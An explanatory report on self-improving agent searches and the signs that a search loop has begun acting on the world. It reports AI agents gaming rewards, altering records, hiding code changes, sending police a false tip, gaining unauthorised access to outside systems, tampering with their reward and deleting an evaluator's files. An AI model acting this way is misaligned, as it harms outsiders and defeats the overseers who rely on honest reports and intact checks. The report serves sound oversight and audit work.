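In SWE-bench, an agent must make a requested change to an existing code repository, often across several files. In the other benchmark, Polyglot, it mostly writes a solution in a single file, in one of several programming languages. The table shows the share of tasks that the starting agent and the best evolved agent each solved.

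| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, language model swapped for o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, language model swapped for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

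The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot is to be expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores. A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the winner's score was probably partly due to luck. Even so, the evolved agent solved more than twice as many tasks as the starting agent on the full benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, which is good evidence that it had not just adapted to quirks of its own tests. The last row is much weaker evidence, since even on 200 tasks a gap of 4.5 points could easily be chance.

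A human programmer might have made some of the changes. The agents became able to view or replace a chosen part of a file instead of the whole file. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of it removed. When only the starting agent made modifications, progress was quick at first and then tapered off. When the loop kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's line of descent included two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

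Agents can game scores of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that learned to earn rewards in training without completing the assigned tasks.

### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at improving its own code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, presented at a 2026 conference, drops this assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the performance of a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks and its descendants average 35%, while agent B solves 45% and its descendants average 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if both had equally many offspring, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

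*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, only modestly above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0%. The two used different language models. Another 2026 system in the same list reached 78.3%, again with a different language model, so the whole difference can't be attributed to better search.

A clade measure scores an agent by its descendants, so it explicitly rewards the agent for what happens later. In the toy game of Krueger and colleagues, selection favoured learners that gave up reward now for better circumstances later. If engineers reset the environment after every trial, an agent can help its descendants only through the code it passes on. If the same loop worked with live accounts, an agent could also leave them a list of easily persuaded customers or a supplier's goodwill. Selection would then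 favour agents that change the world in ways that help their successors, even if no agent planned to, an effect that the benchmark results do not show.

### Whether the loop acts

The candidates in the Darwin Gödel Machine act on their environment. Each command changes the files that later commands depend on, so each task is a control problem in Demski's sense. Kenton and colleagues would generally not call a frozen policy an agent, but a language model can notice during a task that a command had an unexpected effect and change course. The candidate may therefore meet their causal definition of an agent for the length of a task.

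The loop around these agents selects among them and adapts only to the benchmark. If open-source maintainers began to reject long, heavily commented changes, the loop would still return the same agent, because the stored tests would not have changed. The table compares this loop with other searches, the last of which is hypothetical.

| Search | What a candidate can change during a trial | What the loop adapts to |
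|---|---|---|
| Google's scheduler search | Simulated job placements | The simulator |
| Checkout pages on live shoppers | What shoppers see | What shoppers buy |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Files in a container | Stored programming tasks |
| Agents that run a real shop, scored on profit | Orders, prices and messages | Customers' and suppliers' reactions |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot edit the process that keeps the archive and chooses parents. Later systems have loosened this kind of restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that one of them, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. That change makes the loop harder to predict but does not connect it to anything outside the container.

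Giving the candidates internet access can connect the search to the outside world, even if the score is computed entirely on the local computer. Suppose an evaluator checks answers against a stored key, and a website has posted solutions to a fifth of the tasks. An agent that looks up the solutions will outscore an equally able agent that does not, so the search will select it. If the website took the solutions down, a different agent could win, so by the causal test this loop adapts to the web. If the website required registration and accepted false names, the search would favour agents that gave false names. An auditor therefore has to examine what the candidates can reach as well as where the score comes from.

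### A container, a simulated business and live accounts

The same loop can have very different lasting effects depending on where its candidates act. Suppose the shop evolves an agent to order its stock, and one candidate orders 5,000 winter coats in June.

In an isolated container, the order is a line in a test file. A container is a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs, and engineers can delete it after each trial. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in such containers, with strict time limits, limited network access and no ability to change the host computer. A failed trial there leaves behind mainly information, such as a log, a score and, if the agent can still edit code, an entry in the archive. Failed trials still use resources. On SWE-bench, the first two stages of testing alone can involve up to 4,800 task attempts, 60 for each of 80 agents, and a run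 takes about two weeks.

A simulated business adds invented customers, suppliers and money, so no real people are affected. When the coats bankrupt the simulated shop, engineers restart it. But if they let the simulation run on from one candidate to the next, the next agent inherits the unpaid bill and scores badly for something it did not do. Anthropic has published case studies that include agents altering records and hiding a code change, so the next agent could also inherit misleading records.

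Agents can also carry tactics from a simulation into real use. The bidding agents of Ying and colleagues, which competed for contracts from a simulated client, made more false statements after rewriting their strategies. If a company deploys the winner of such a search, it deploys an agent with the same habit.

With live accounts, a supplier ships the coats and charges the shop for them. Deleting the candidate's code doesn't cancel its orders or recall its emails. The shop may be able to return the coats, but it can't make a customer forget an insulting message. The next candidate starts with whatever money and goodwill remain.

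An agent that can't complete its task may also try something else, whereas a bad candidate in most program searches just gives bad output, such as a scheduling rule that ranks machines badly. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent failed four out of five tasks on SWE-bench, and a search that starts with an agent this weak will run many stuck agents in its environment before it finds a good one.

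### Tests that affected outsiders

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its job was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), the tip ended up as spam and never reached the detectives.

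Twelve weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of unintended action on real websites, including some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

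None of this was an evolutionary search, but a candidate with live access in such a search would also affect outsiders during its trial, before anyone sees a score. An agent can practise tasks on web pages without a reply from the police, so an evaluator that checked only whether the agent had filled in and sent the form could have counted the false tip as a success. An evolutionary loop using that evaluator would then have made new agents from the one that sent the tip.

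Two groups of more serious incidents give some idea of how often this can happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against misuse in hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

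In the other group, the developers thought the environment was sealed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have obtained internet access.

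These figures imply rates of about one run in five and one in 47,000. Over 4,800 attempts, the first rate would produce about 1,000 incidents, and the second would have about a one-in-ten chance of producing any. Neither is a forecast for an ordinary coding search, because both come from hacking exercises with safeguards removed, and the two groups count slightly different things. Still, the wide gap shows how much the rate depends on the environment and the task, and why a small pilot without incidents offers little reassurance about a loop that will run thousands of trials.

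Anthropic reports that the models never deviated from trying to solve the exercises they had been set, and that in some cases they tried to stop. This is only partly reassuring for a search loop, because the loop selects for solving the exercise. Anthropic observes that hacking evaluations already create "selection pressure towards persistence and creativity" in getting around obstacles. An evolutionary search would also pass those traits on to the next generation.

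### Training without live internet

OpenAI has responded to similar problems by cutting off internet access when training its frontier models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the decision in October, after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. For the research stage, it calls for containing models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.

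The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during training. It also reports that OpenAI can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Halting output limits how long an incident lasts but can't prevent its first action. If 100 agents each took one action every five seconds, 700 actions could go through before the halt took effect.

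OpenAI's training is not an evolutionary search either. It adjusts a model's weights, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine edits code and leaves the weights unchanged. But both make many attempts, score them and build on the ones that did well before anyone has vetted the result, so the case for isolation applies to both. However, a loop without live access cannot score its candidates by what real customers do.

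Isolation also does not stop a loop from producing an agent that will behave badly once somebody connects it to real systems. To test this, Anthropic trained a model in 80 environments where Anthropic knew models could cheat. The researchers then put the model in simulated scenarios where another language model invented the result of every tool call, so nothing it did could reach a real system. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

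That result concerns habits stored in weights, which a search over agent code does not change. But the search can still pass on habits through written instructions. For example, an instruction to keep trying until every test passes may raise scores in a container, and every descendant that keeps the instruction will follow it with whatever access it has.

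## Warning signs that a search loop has begun to act

Engineers can connect a search to live users or equipment by changing only its evaluator, and outsiders may not notice. Good results don't establish whether the search has begun to act, either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as AI systems become more capable, success at a task becomes weaker evidence of their goals, because a system with the wrong goals may still find it useful to perform well. The table lists eight specific signs. Some are based on effects that researchers have measured, mostly outside program search, and the others are inferences from the definitions of agency and from how existing loops work.

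| Sign | Support |
|---|---|
| Outputs change when only people's or equipment's responses change | Measured on an evolved circuit, inferred for people |
| A candidate's score depends on which candidates ran before or beside it | Measured in tests of recommenders, inferred for program search |
| Gains shrink on fresh users or after a reset | Lasting changes in users measured in product tests, inferred for program search |
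| The loop allocates its own traffic, money or equipment | Inferred |
| It plans trials from a record of live results | Inferred |
| It edits its own reward or measurement | Inferred, though searches have exploited flawed measurements |
| It runs with no end point | Inferred |
| Human approval moves from before a trial to after it | Inferred |

### Changing only the responses

The first sign is that the loop would return a different program if shoppers responded differently. Under the causal definition, such a loop is an agent with respect to shoppers. Testing for this is difficult because an experimenter has to change one response while holding the code, the starting program and the stored data fixed.

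When Thompson moved his evolved circuits to another region of the chip, the search adapted. Engineers can run a similar test for shoppers by using a copy of the loop and simulated customers.

If a loop keeps records, engineers can also test it without involving users. They copy the loop and its record, swap the live results of two past candidates in the copied record, and have the copied loop propose its next trials without running them. If the proposals follow the swapped results, the loop is adapting to its record of what people did. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the engineers need many runs with each version of the record. Suppose the loop proposes a countdown timer in 16 of 20 runs with the true record and in 5 of 20 with the altered one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a thousand.

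A negative result is harder to interpret, because the method of Kenton and colleagues can detect a decision only if the experimenter's change alters which choice is best and the system can learn about the change. If the page with the timer outsells the plain page by a wide margin, a slight rise in shoppers' suspicion will not change which page wins, even in a loop that would respond to a larger rise. Engineers should therefore try changes of several sizes.

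### Scores that depend on other candidates

When a trial changes the conditions for later trials, selection can favour candidates for the changes they cause. This is how cooperation came to be favoured in the toy game of Krueger and colleagues, where each move set the conditions for the next. A simple test is to insert a fixed reference program at random points among the candidates and compare its scores according to what ran just before it. If the shop's old checkout page makes 40 sales per 1,000 visitors after plain pages but only 37 after pages with timers, and the gap persists over many repeats, the timers are probably affecting later trials. Without random placement, a holiday or a sale could produce the same pattern.

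Online experimenters already look for carry-over when they give the same people several versions in turn. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) gives the extreme example of a version with a bug so bad that users don't come back for the next one. It suggests a "wash-out" period between versions, which gives short-lived effects time to fade but won't bring back users who have left for good.

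Candidates can also affect one another during a test, because many recommenders keep learning as they run and draw on a shared pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They studied a test at Google in which a new algorithm promoted recently published content in some countries while the old algorithm continued in the others. Engagement with new content also rose in countries that kept the old algorithm, most of all where people's tastes overlapped with those in countries with the new one. The old algorithm probably learned which new items were appealing from data produced by viewers in the countries with the new algorithm. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous. In their simulations, the error sometimes inflated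 an algorithm's take-up rate almost tenfold.

They compared three ways to reduce the bias:

- Each algorithm can learn only from its own users. Both then have less data, which may hurt one more than the other.
- Experimenters can divide the items as well as the users, which also leaves each algorithm with a smaller catalogue.
- Experimenters can assign whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to one algorithm. This makes the results less precise, and some influence still leaks between clusters.

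*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes a fourth, which keeps the shared data but weights each data point by how likely it is to have come from each algorithm's users. Engineers can check for the warning sign by running the same comparison with shared and with separate data. If the result changes by more than having less data per candidate can explain, the candidates' scores depend on one another.

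Brennan and colleagues want an A/B test to include the feedback between an algorithm and its own users but exclude feedback from its rival. Separating the data this way is sensible for measuring one algorithm. In a search loop, however, it also gives each candidate the full benefit of any change it causes in its own users, much like the learners in the toy game that each had their own environment. A more accurate trial may therefore strengthen selection for candidates that change their users. This is an inference that none of these studies tested.

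When two algorithms share data, the worse one can even win a comparison between them. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes an imagined platform that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. A greedy algorithm tries each company once, then always recommends the one with the best average rating. Suppose a good company pleases 80% of its customers and a bad one pleases 20%. There is a 4% chance that the good company disappoints its first customer while the bad one pleases its own. If that happens, the greedy algorithm never tries the good company again.

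In an A/B test against an algorithm that keeps trying both companies, the greedy algorithm escapes this trap by learning from the other algorithm's data. It wins the test because it benefits from exploration without doing any itself. Once the platform gives it all the traffic, that exploration stops, and over time the greedy algorithm does worse than the one it beat. Li and colleagues proved this reversal for several pairs of algorithms and reproduced it in simulations.

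The proposed alarm is a fall in the average result across all users as the apparent winner's share of traffic rises. Such a fall may mean that the winner depended on its rival. The test fits normal practice, since companies usually increase a new algorithm's share in steps. However, the proofs cover only a few standard algorithms, and an unrelated fall in demand could also set off the alarm. Still, the alarm takes little effort to run, and a program search that builds on apparent winners could accumulate many programs that depend on their rivals in this way.

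### Fresh users and long holdouts

A program may score well partly because it has already changed the people who use it. To find out, experimenters can divide people at random into three groups and follow them over two periods. The first group keeps the old program throughout, the second uses the new one throughout, and the third switches from old to new at the start of the second period. In that period, the second and third groups use the same program at the same time and differ only in how long they have used it. The effect of past exposure is therefore

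average score of long-exposed users − average score of newly exposed users.

This approach comes from *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015). A companion article, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), explains that the researchers were studying how people become more or less inclined to interact with the ads beside Google's search results.

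Suppose the shop's old page makes 40 sales per 1,000 visitors. In the second period, the new page makes 46 among shoppers who have used it for a month and 43 among those seeing it for the first time. Half of the six extra sales come from something that happened to shoppers during the month. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 46 and 43, the shop needs about 74,000 shoppers in each group. Detecting the whole gain, from 40 to 46, takes only about 18,000 per group, so a company can easily run trials that are large enough to pick the better page but too small to detect this sign.

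Such a gain may be harmless, because people also need time to learn their way around a better menu. The opposite pattern, in which a gain fades as people get used to a change, is also common. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe a test on Microsoft's news homepage that replaced a link to Outlook.com with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase on the button shrank quickly each day. Many people had probably clicked because the button no longer did what they expected, and Microsoft stopped the test early. A search scored on a few days of clicks would have kept the change. Sadeghi and colleagues also describe a version of the test that needs no third group but makes it harder to tell learning from seasonal changes.

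Luck can also produce this sign, because the best of many candidates usually does worse on a retest, whoever the users are. Engineers should retest the winner and the old program at the same time, on both fresh and long-exposed users. Luck in the original trial lowers the retested gain equally in both groups, so a gap between them suggests that the long-exposed users have changed. Laboratories can clean or replace the equipment and rerun the leading candidates. A recipe that won because its residue spoiled other recipes' runs would then lose its lead.

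Detecting slower changes requires a long-term holdout, a random group of users who stay on an older version for months or years. To check a loop, a company can keep this group on the program that ran before the loop began and give everyone else whatever the loop currently selects. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, call this type of test a cumulative holdback. It can't easily show which change was responsible for an effect, but it measures the combined effect of all the changes. That is enough to find out whether a loop has been changing people, provided the holdout's program does not learn from the other users' data.

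Their report draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that long-term effects usually point in the same direction as short-term ones. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, pricing and aggressive attempts to raise revenue:

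- Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality filters. After a month, they were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more items shown to them. After two years, they were less active than other users.
- YouTube gave lower rankings to videos that it considered trashy or similar to tabloid stories. Watch time was 0.5% lower three weeks later, but by the three-month mark it had overtaken that of the holdout group.

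A loop that scored candidates on three weeks of watch time would have rejected YouTube's change. Netflix's 95% figure describes ordinary product tests, and a search that tries many candidates and keeps those with the highest short-term scores may find more of the exceptions. One participant explained that activity after seven days may predict activity after 60, but a team could raise the seven-day number by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and that number would then stop predicting the 60-day one. A search could find the same trick without anyone intending it.

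Participants also estimated that a change in social media ranking takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week trial captures about 15% of it.

*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses several problems with long tests, including survivorship bias. If a loop drives cautious shoppers away, the average among those who remain can rise, so the analysis has to count everyone in the original groups. *SQR* (2018) says that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and advises running one only to answer a clear question. One such question is whether a loop has changed its users.

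### What the loop controls

The other five signs concern the powers engineers have given the loop. Engineers can check for these signs in permissions and logs, without experimenting on users.

One warning sign is that the loop assigns its own traffic, money or equipment. It then determines how many people each trial reaches. Success can also bring a candidate more resources, so one trial's result changes what the next can do. To check for this, engineers can look up which account started, enlarged or ended each trial. They can also fix the allocation for several rounds and see whether different candidates win. The sign is weak by itself, because a bandit algorithm that moves visitors between two approved pages also allocates traffic but can do little harm.

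Planning from a record of live results matters more, because the loop can then choose what to propose based on how similar candidates affected people. Swapping entries in a copy of the record tests directly for this kind of planning. Deleting most of the record might not stop it. When Wang and colleagues gave YouTube's agent only its five best past results in an offline task, it scored −0.72, close to the −0.84 it reached with the full history (lower is better). The uncertainty ranges were wide, but a short summary of what worked may be enough for planning.

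The power to edit the reward or the measurement is the most concerning of the five signs, because the loop can then raise its score by changing what counts as success. Searches have exploited measurements even without permission to edit them. In one case, an evolved program deleted the files that its evaluator used for comparison. One test is to keep the original measurement where the loop cannot reach it and score every winner with both the original and the loop's version. If the score on the loop's version keeps rising while the score on the original stays flat or falls, the loop is probably not improving the product.

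A loop with no end point never returns a final answer, so it affects the world only through its trials. Engineers can ask what would stop the loop and what it would return then. They can also freeze the current program for a random group of users while the loop continues for the rest. If the frozen program does just as well, further trials are adding little. If it falls behind, either the world is changing or the loop keeps finding new ways to influence people, and the tests on fresh users can help to tell these apart. The lack of an end point is a weak sign because many harmless systems, such as spam filters that companies retrain every night, also have none.

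The last sign is that people begin approving candidates after their trials instead of before. By then a candidate may already have affected users, and the reviewer can only decide whether those effects continue. The logs should show when someone first approved each specific candidate, when the first user encountered it, and how many people it reached in between. Even approval before a trial provides little control if the reviewers never reject anything.

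### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system pursues a given goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares two predictions of the system's choices, one assuming that the system pursues the goal with some level of skill and the other assuming that it chooses at random. MEG is how much better the first prediction is than the second, using whichever level of skill fits best.

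In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal chances, and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese with probability *p*, then

MEG = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, one that finds it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because failing that consistently is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

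The shop's loops fit the same formula. Suppose that each week shoppers are equally likely to trust or distrust countdown timers, and a loop then picks a page. A sealed loop that always picks the page with the timer is right half the time and scores 0 for the goal of raising sales. A live loop that picks the right page 80% of the time scores 0.19 a week, or about 10 over a year. A score of 10 corresponds to odds of roughly 20,000 to one in favour of the loop pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random.

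MacDermott and colleagues proved two results about measuring goal-directedness that would help an auditor. First, a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so a positive score requires some causal route from the loop to the outcome. Second, if a loop aims at next month's sales but can affect them only through shoppers' behaviour this week, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards that behaviour as towards the sales. An auditor who measures the right things this week therefore doesn't have to wait for next month's sales figures.

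In a test of the measure, an agent had to reach a goal in a small grid world while avoiding a cliff. The score fell as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system was trying. Similarly, if almost any new page would raise the shop's sales, finding one is weak evidence that the loop was trying to raise them.

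MEG would be harder to apply to a whole program search than to the grid world. Someone would have to decide what counts as one of the loop's decisions, which could be a line of code, a candidate or a share of traffic. The calculation requires running different policies in the environment, and on a live service each run is another trial on people. It may also be too slow for a system with as many options as a search over programs. The result also depends on which outcomes the auditor chooses to measure. Any deterministic system can look perfectly goal-directed when measured against its own output. An auditor who does not measure loyalty will miss a loop that is changing it.

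The MEG score also describes only the conditions in which someone observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a real goal from one that merely fits past behaviour. The two methods would work well together on a search loop, since the intervention would show whether the loop adapts to shoppers and MEG would measure how consistently it does.

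Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They argue that a measure shows only how well a chosen model fits a system, and that every goal has close variants. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A shop's loop might likewise be pursuing sales, same-day sales or sales to impulsive shoppers. Experiments like the one that separates same-day sales from loyalty can distinguish some of these goals.

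Their point about several agents is harder to answer. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on how the other decides, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem arises when shoppers learn to wait for a loop's discounts while the loop learns when they buy. A realistic measurement for a large live service therefore seems some way off, so the eight signs are more practical for now.

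### Four loops compared

The table applies the signs to Google's search for a scheduling rule, YouTube's recommender, Thompson's tone circuit (a sealed laboratory loop), and Bohrnsen's AI advertising agencies (a marketing loop on live traffic). Most verdicts are inferences from how each system works. "Not reported" marks points that the account by Wang and colleagues does not cover.

| Sign | AlphaEvolve's scheduler | YouTube's recommender | Thompson's tone circuit | Advertising agencies |
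|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs follow real responses | No, the search used a simulator | Yes, by design | Yes, it adapted to a new part of the chip | Yes, by design |
| Scores depend on other candidates | No, trials used stored snapshots | Not reported | Not intended, because of the reset | Unclear |
| Gains shrink on fresh users or after a reset | No, they held on new workloads | Not reported | No, every trial followed a reset | Unclear |
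| Allocates its own resources | None in the real fleet | Yes, it assigns traffic and ends trials | No, every circuit got the same test | Yes, within $100 a week each |
| Plans from live results | No | Yes | Only by breeding from high scorers | Yes, from weekly figures |
| Edits its reward or measurement | No | Partly: the network's reward, not the business metrics | No | Unclear, though Bohrnsen set the goal |
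| No end point | No | Not reported, though it runs daily | No, 5,000 generations | No, four weeks |
| Approval comes after trials | No, engineers decided before rollout | Yes, engineers review the results | No one approved single trials | Unclear |

YouTube's loop shows the most warning signs, and nearly all of them concern what it can do. The published account gives almost no evidence on whether the loop has changed viewers, because it reports no long-term holdout and no check for carry-over or shared data. YouTube may well run such checks, as large platforms often do.

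Adding up the signs would be misleading, because how much a loop adapts to its effects is separate from how far those effects can spread. A loop becomes worrying when it adapts strongly and its effects can spread far. Thompson's search clearly adapted to the physical world, yet it was harmless because each circuit could affect only one pin for a few seconds. The advertising agencies showed three signs but had little money and only four weeks.

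### A threshold or a matter of degree

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer for each thing a loop might influence, while MEG gives a number. Both are useful because connecting a loop to the world is a single step, but its response to the world can then grow gradually.

Suppose the shop scores pages by a mixture, with weight *w* on live sales and 1 − *w* on simulated sales. In the simulator, the timer page makes 50 sales per 1,000 visitors and the plain page makes 40. Among real shoppers, who have become suspicious, the timer page makes only 30 and the plain page still makes 40. The timer page's score is

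50(1 − *w*) + 30*w* = 50 − 20*w*,

and the plain page's score is always 40. The loop switches to the plain page once *w* is greater than one half. If shoppers disliked the timer so much that nobody bought, it would switch once *w* passed one fifth. At *w* = 0, no change in shoppers could affect the result. Any positive weight lets the loop adapt to a large enough change, and a greater weight lets it adapt to smaller ones. Each response has its own threshold, and the loop crosses more of them as live results count for more.

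Companies still need definite points at which a stricter review begins. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates AI systems on several aspects of intention and uses the levels as thresholds for managing risk. The scale for purpose runs from 0, purely reactive behaviour, to 4, self-directed agency sustained across contexts. The test measures how consistently a system acts over successive turns and under attempts to redirect it, so it would need changes to rate a search loop whose "turns" are trials lasting weeks.

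For program search, the clearest thresholds are changes in what the loop may do, such as its first live trial, its first trial of a candidate that nobody has approved, and its first edit to its own reward. Engineers can date each one from the logs. It is harder to track how much live results influence the loop's choices, because that influence can grow as results accumulate, even if nobody changes the code.

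## Using real-world results without letting the loop act

A company usually needs real-world results to find programs that work for real customers, but it can choose how the search uses those results. It can score candidates on records of past behaviour, limit what a live trial can reward, leave changes in people out of the score, or have someone approve every trial. Each restriction reduces performance somewhat, and according to one well-known argument, competition will push companies to drop them all.

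### Scoring on logged data

Plain replay can't show how customers would have responded to a program that treated them differently. Off-policy evaluation can, within limits, if the old program made some of its choices at random. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, examine its basic formula, inverse propensity weighting:

V̂ = (1/*N*) × Σ *R*ᵢ × π_new(*A*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ) / π_old(*A*ᵢ | *X*ᵢ).

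*N* is the number of logged visits. For visit *i*, *X*ᵢ is what the old program knew about the visitor, *A*ᵢ is what it showed them and *R*ᵢ is the result. π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old program and the candidate, respectively, would show *A*ᵢ to that visitor. A visit therefore counts for more if the candidate is more likely than the old program to show *A*ᵢ.

Suppose the online shop's old program showed its plain checkout page to 9,000 visitors and the page with a countdown timer to 1,000, chosen at random. They made 360 and 50 purchases. A candidate program would show each page half the time. Its estimated purchase rate is

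(360 × 0.5/0.9 + 50 × 0.5/0.1) / 10,000 = (200 + 250) / 10,000 = 0.045,

or 45 purchases per 1,000 visitors, and no visitor had to see the candidate.

Large weights make the estimate noisy, because a few purchases then decide the result. If all shoppers are alike, the variance is

(1/*N*) × [Σ π_new(*a*)² × μ(*a*) / π_old(*a*) − *V*²],

where μ(*a*) is the purchase rate on page *a*, *V* is the candidate's true purchase rate and the sum runs over the pages. It grows quickly when a candidate often does something that the old program rarely did. The table gives the standard error for 10,000 logged visits.

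| Candidate | Largest weight | Standard error, purchases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same choices as the old program | 1 | 2.0 |
| Timer for half the visitors | 5 | 3.7 |
| Timer for everyone | 10 | 7.1 |
| Timer for everyone, if the old program had shown it to only 1% | 100 | 22 |

A search makes the problem worse. As in live trials, the luckiest of a hundred equally good candidates will score about 2.5 standard errors too high if their errors are independent. That is 5 purchases per 1,000 for candidates that resemble the old program, but 18 for candidates that always do something the old program did a tenth of the time. The search will therefore tend to pick candidates that differ from the old program because their scores are less reliable.

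*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) focuses on capping the weights, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate. With a cap of 5, the candidate that shows everyone the timer would score 25 instead of 50. This bias lowers the scores of unfamiliar candidates, so the search favors familiar ones. Doubly robust methods start from a model's predictions and use the weighted data to correct them. *GrowthHacker* (2025) explains that the resulting estimates are unbiased if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right, but the 2018 paper found these estimates too noisy for recommendation.

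Weighting can't help with an option the old program never showed, so a search can use the log to find rules for choosing among existing pages, but not to write new pages. Options the old program rarely showed are nearly as hard to evaluate. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a candidate that recommended only the ten best. A log of 1,000 visits from an old program that concentrated on items that already looked good was as accurate as a log of 100,000 visits from one that chose uniformly. Only about 100 of those 100,000 visits would have involved the ten best items.

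So the method still requires randomizing some of what real people see. Its advantage is that engineers can fix the options and the odds beforehand, and no candidate's score changes what visitors see while the search runs. Because the log is already complete, a candidate can't raise its score by influencing shoppers.

Scoring programs against the log may still favor pressure tactics that worked on past shoppers. The formula also assumes that each result depends only on what the visitor saw on that visit. This may not hold, because shoppers who believe an occasional countdown may stop believing it if they see one every time. If the company releases each winner and logs the reactions for the next search, the whole process still adapts to people, though more slowly.

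Logged data work best when the program has little influence on the events it responds to. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for rules that decide how much stock to order. A language model writes the rules, and the system runs them on past demand, which depends little on how a shop reorders. A person can name a trusted reference rule for each period. The system replaces it with a new rule only if a statistical test on the replayed data certifies the new rule as safe compared with the reference. Otherwise, the system uses an older certified rule or the reference. The system beat conventional rules in 83% of comparisons on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data. Huang and colleagues caution that results on past demand may not match results after deployment, because demand changes.

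### Limiting what a live trial can reward

If a company does need live trials, it can limit which of their effects count. It can set a short, fixed period after which results no longer affect the score, reset equipment between trials, and give each candidate users who have not encountered an earlier candidate. Together, these measures largely prevent a candidate from benefiting from conditions its predecessors created. In the toy game of Krueger and colleagues, a learner with a fresh environment and a trial of one or two steps gains nothing by cooperating.

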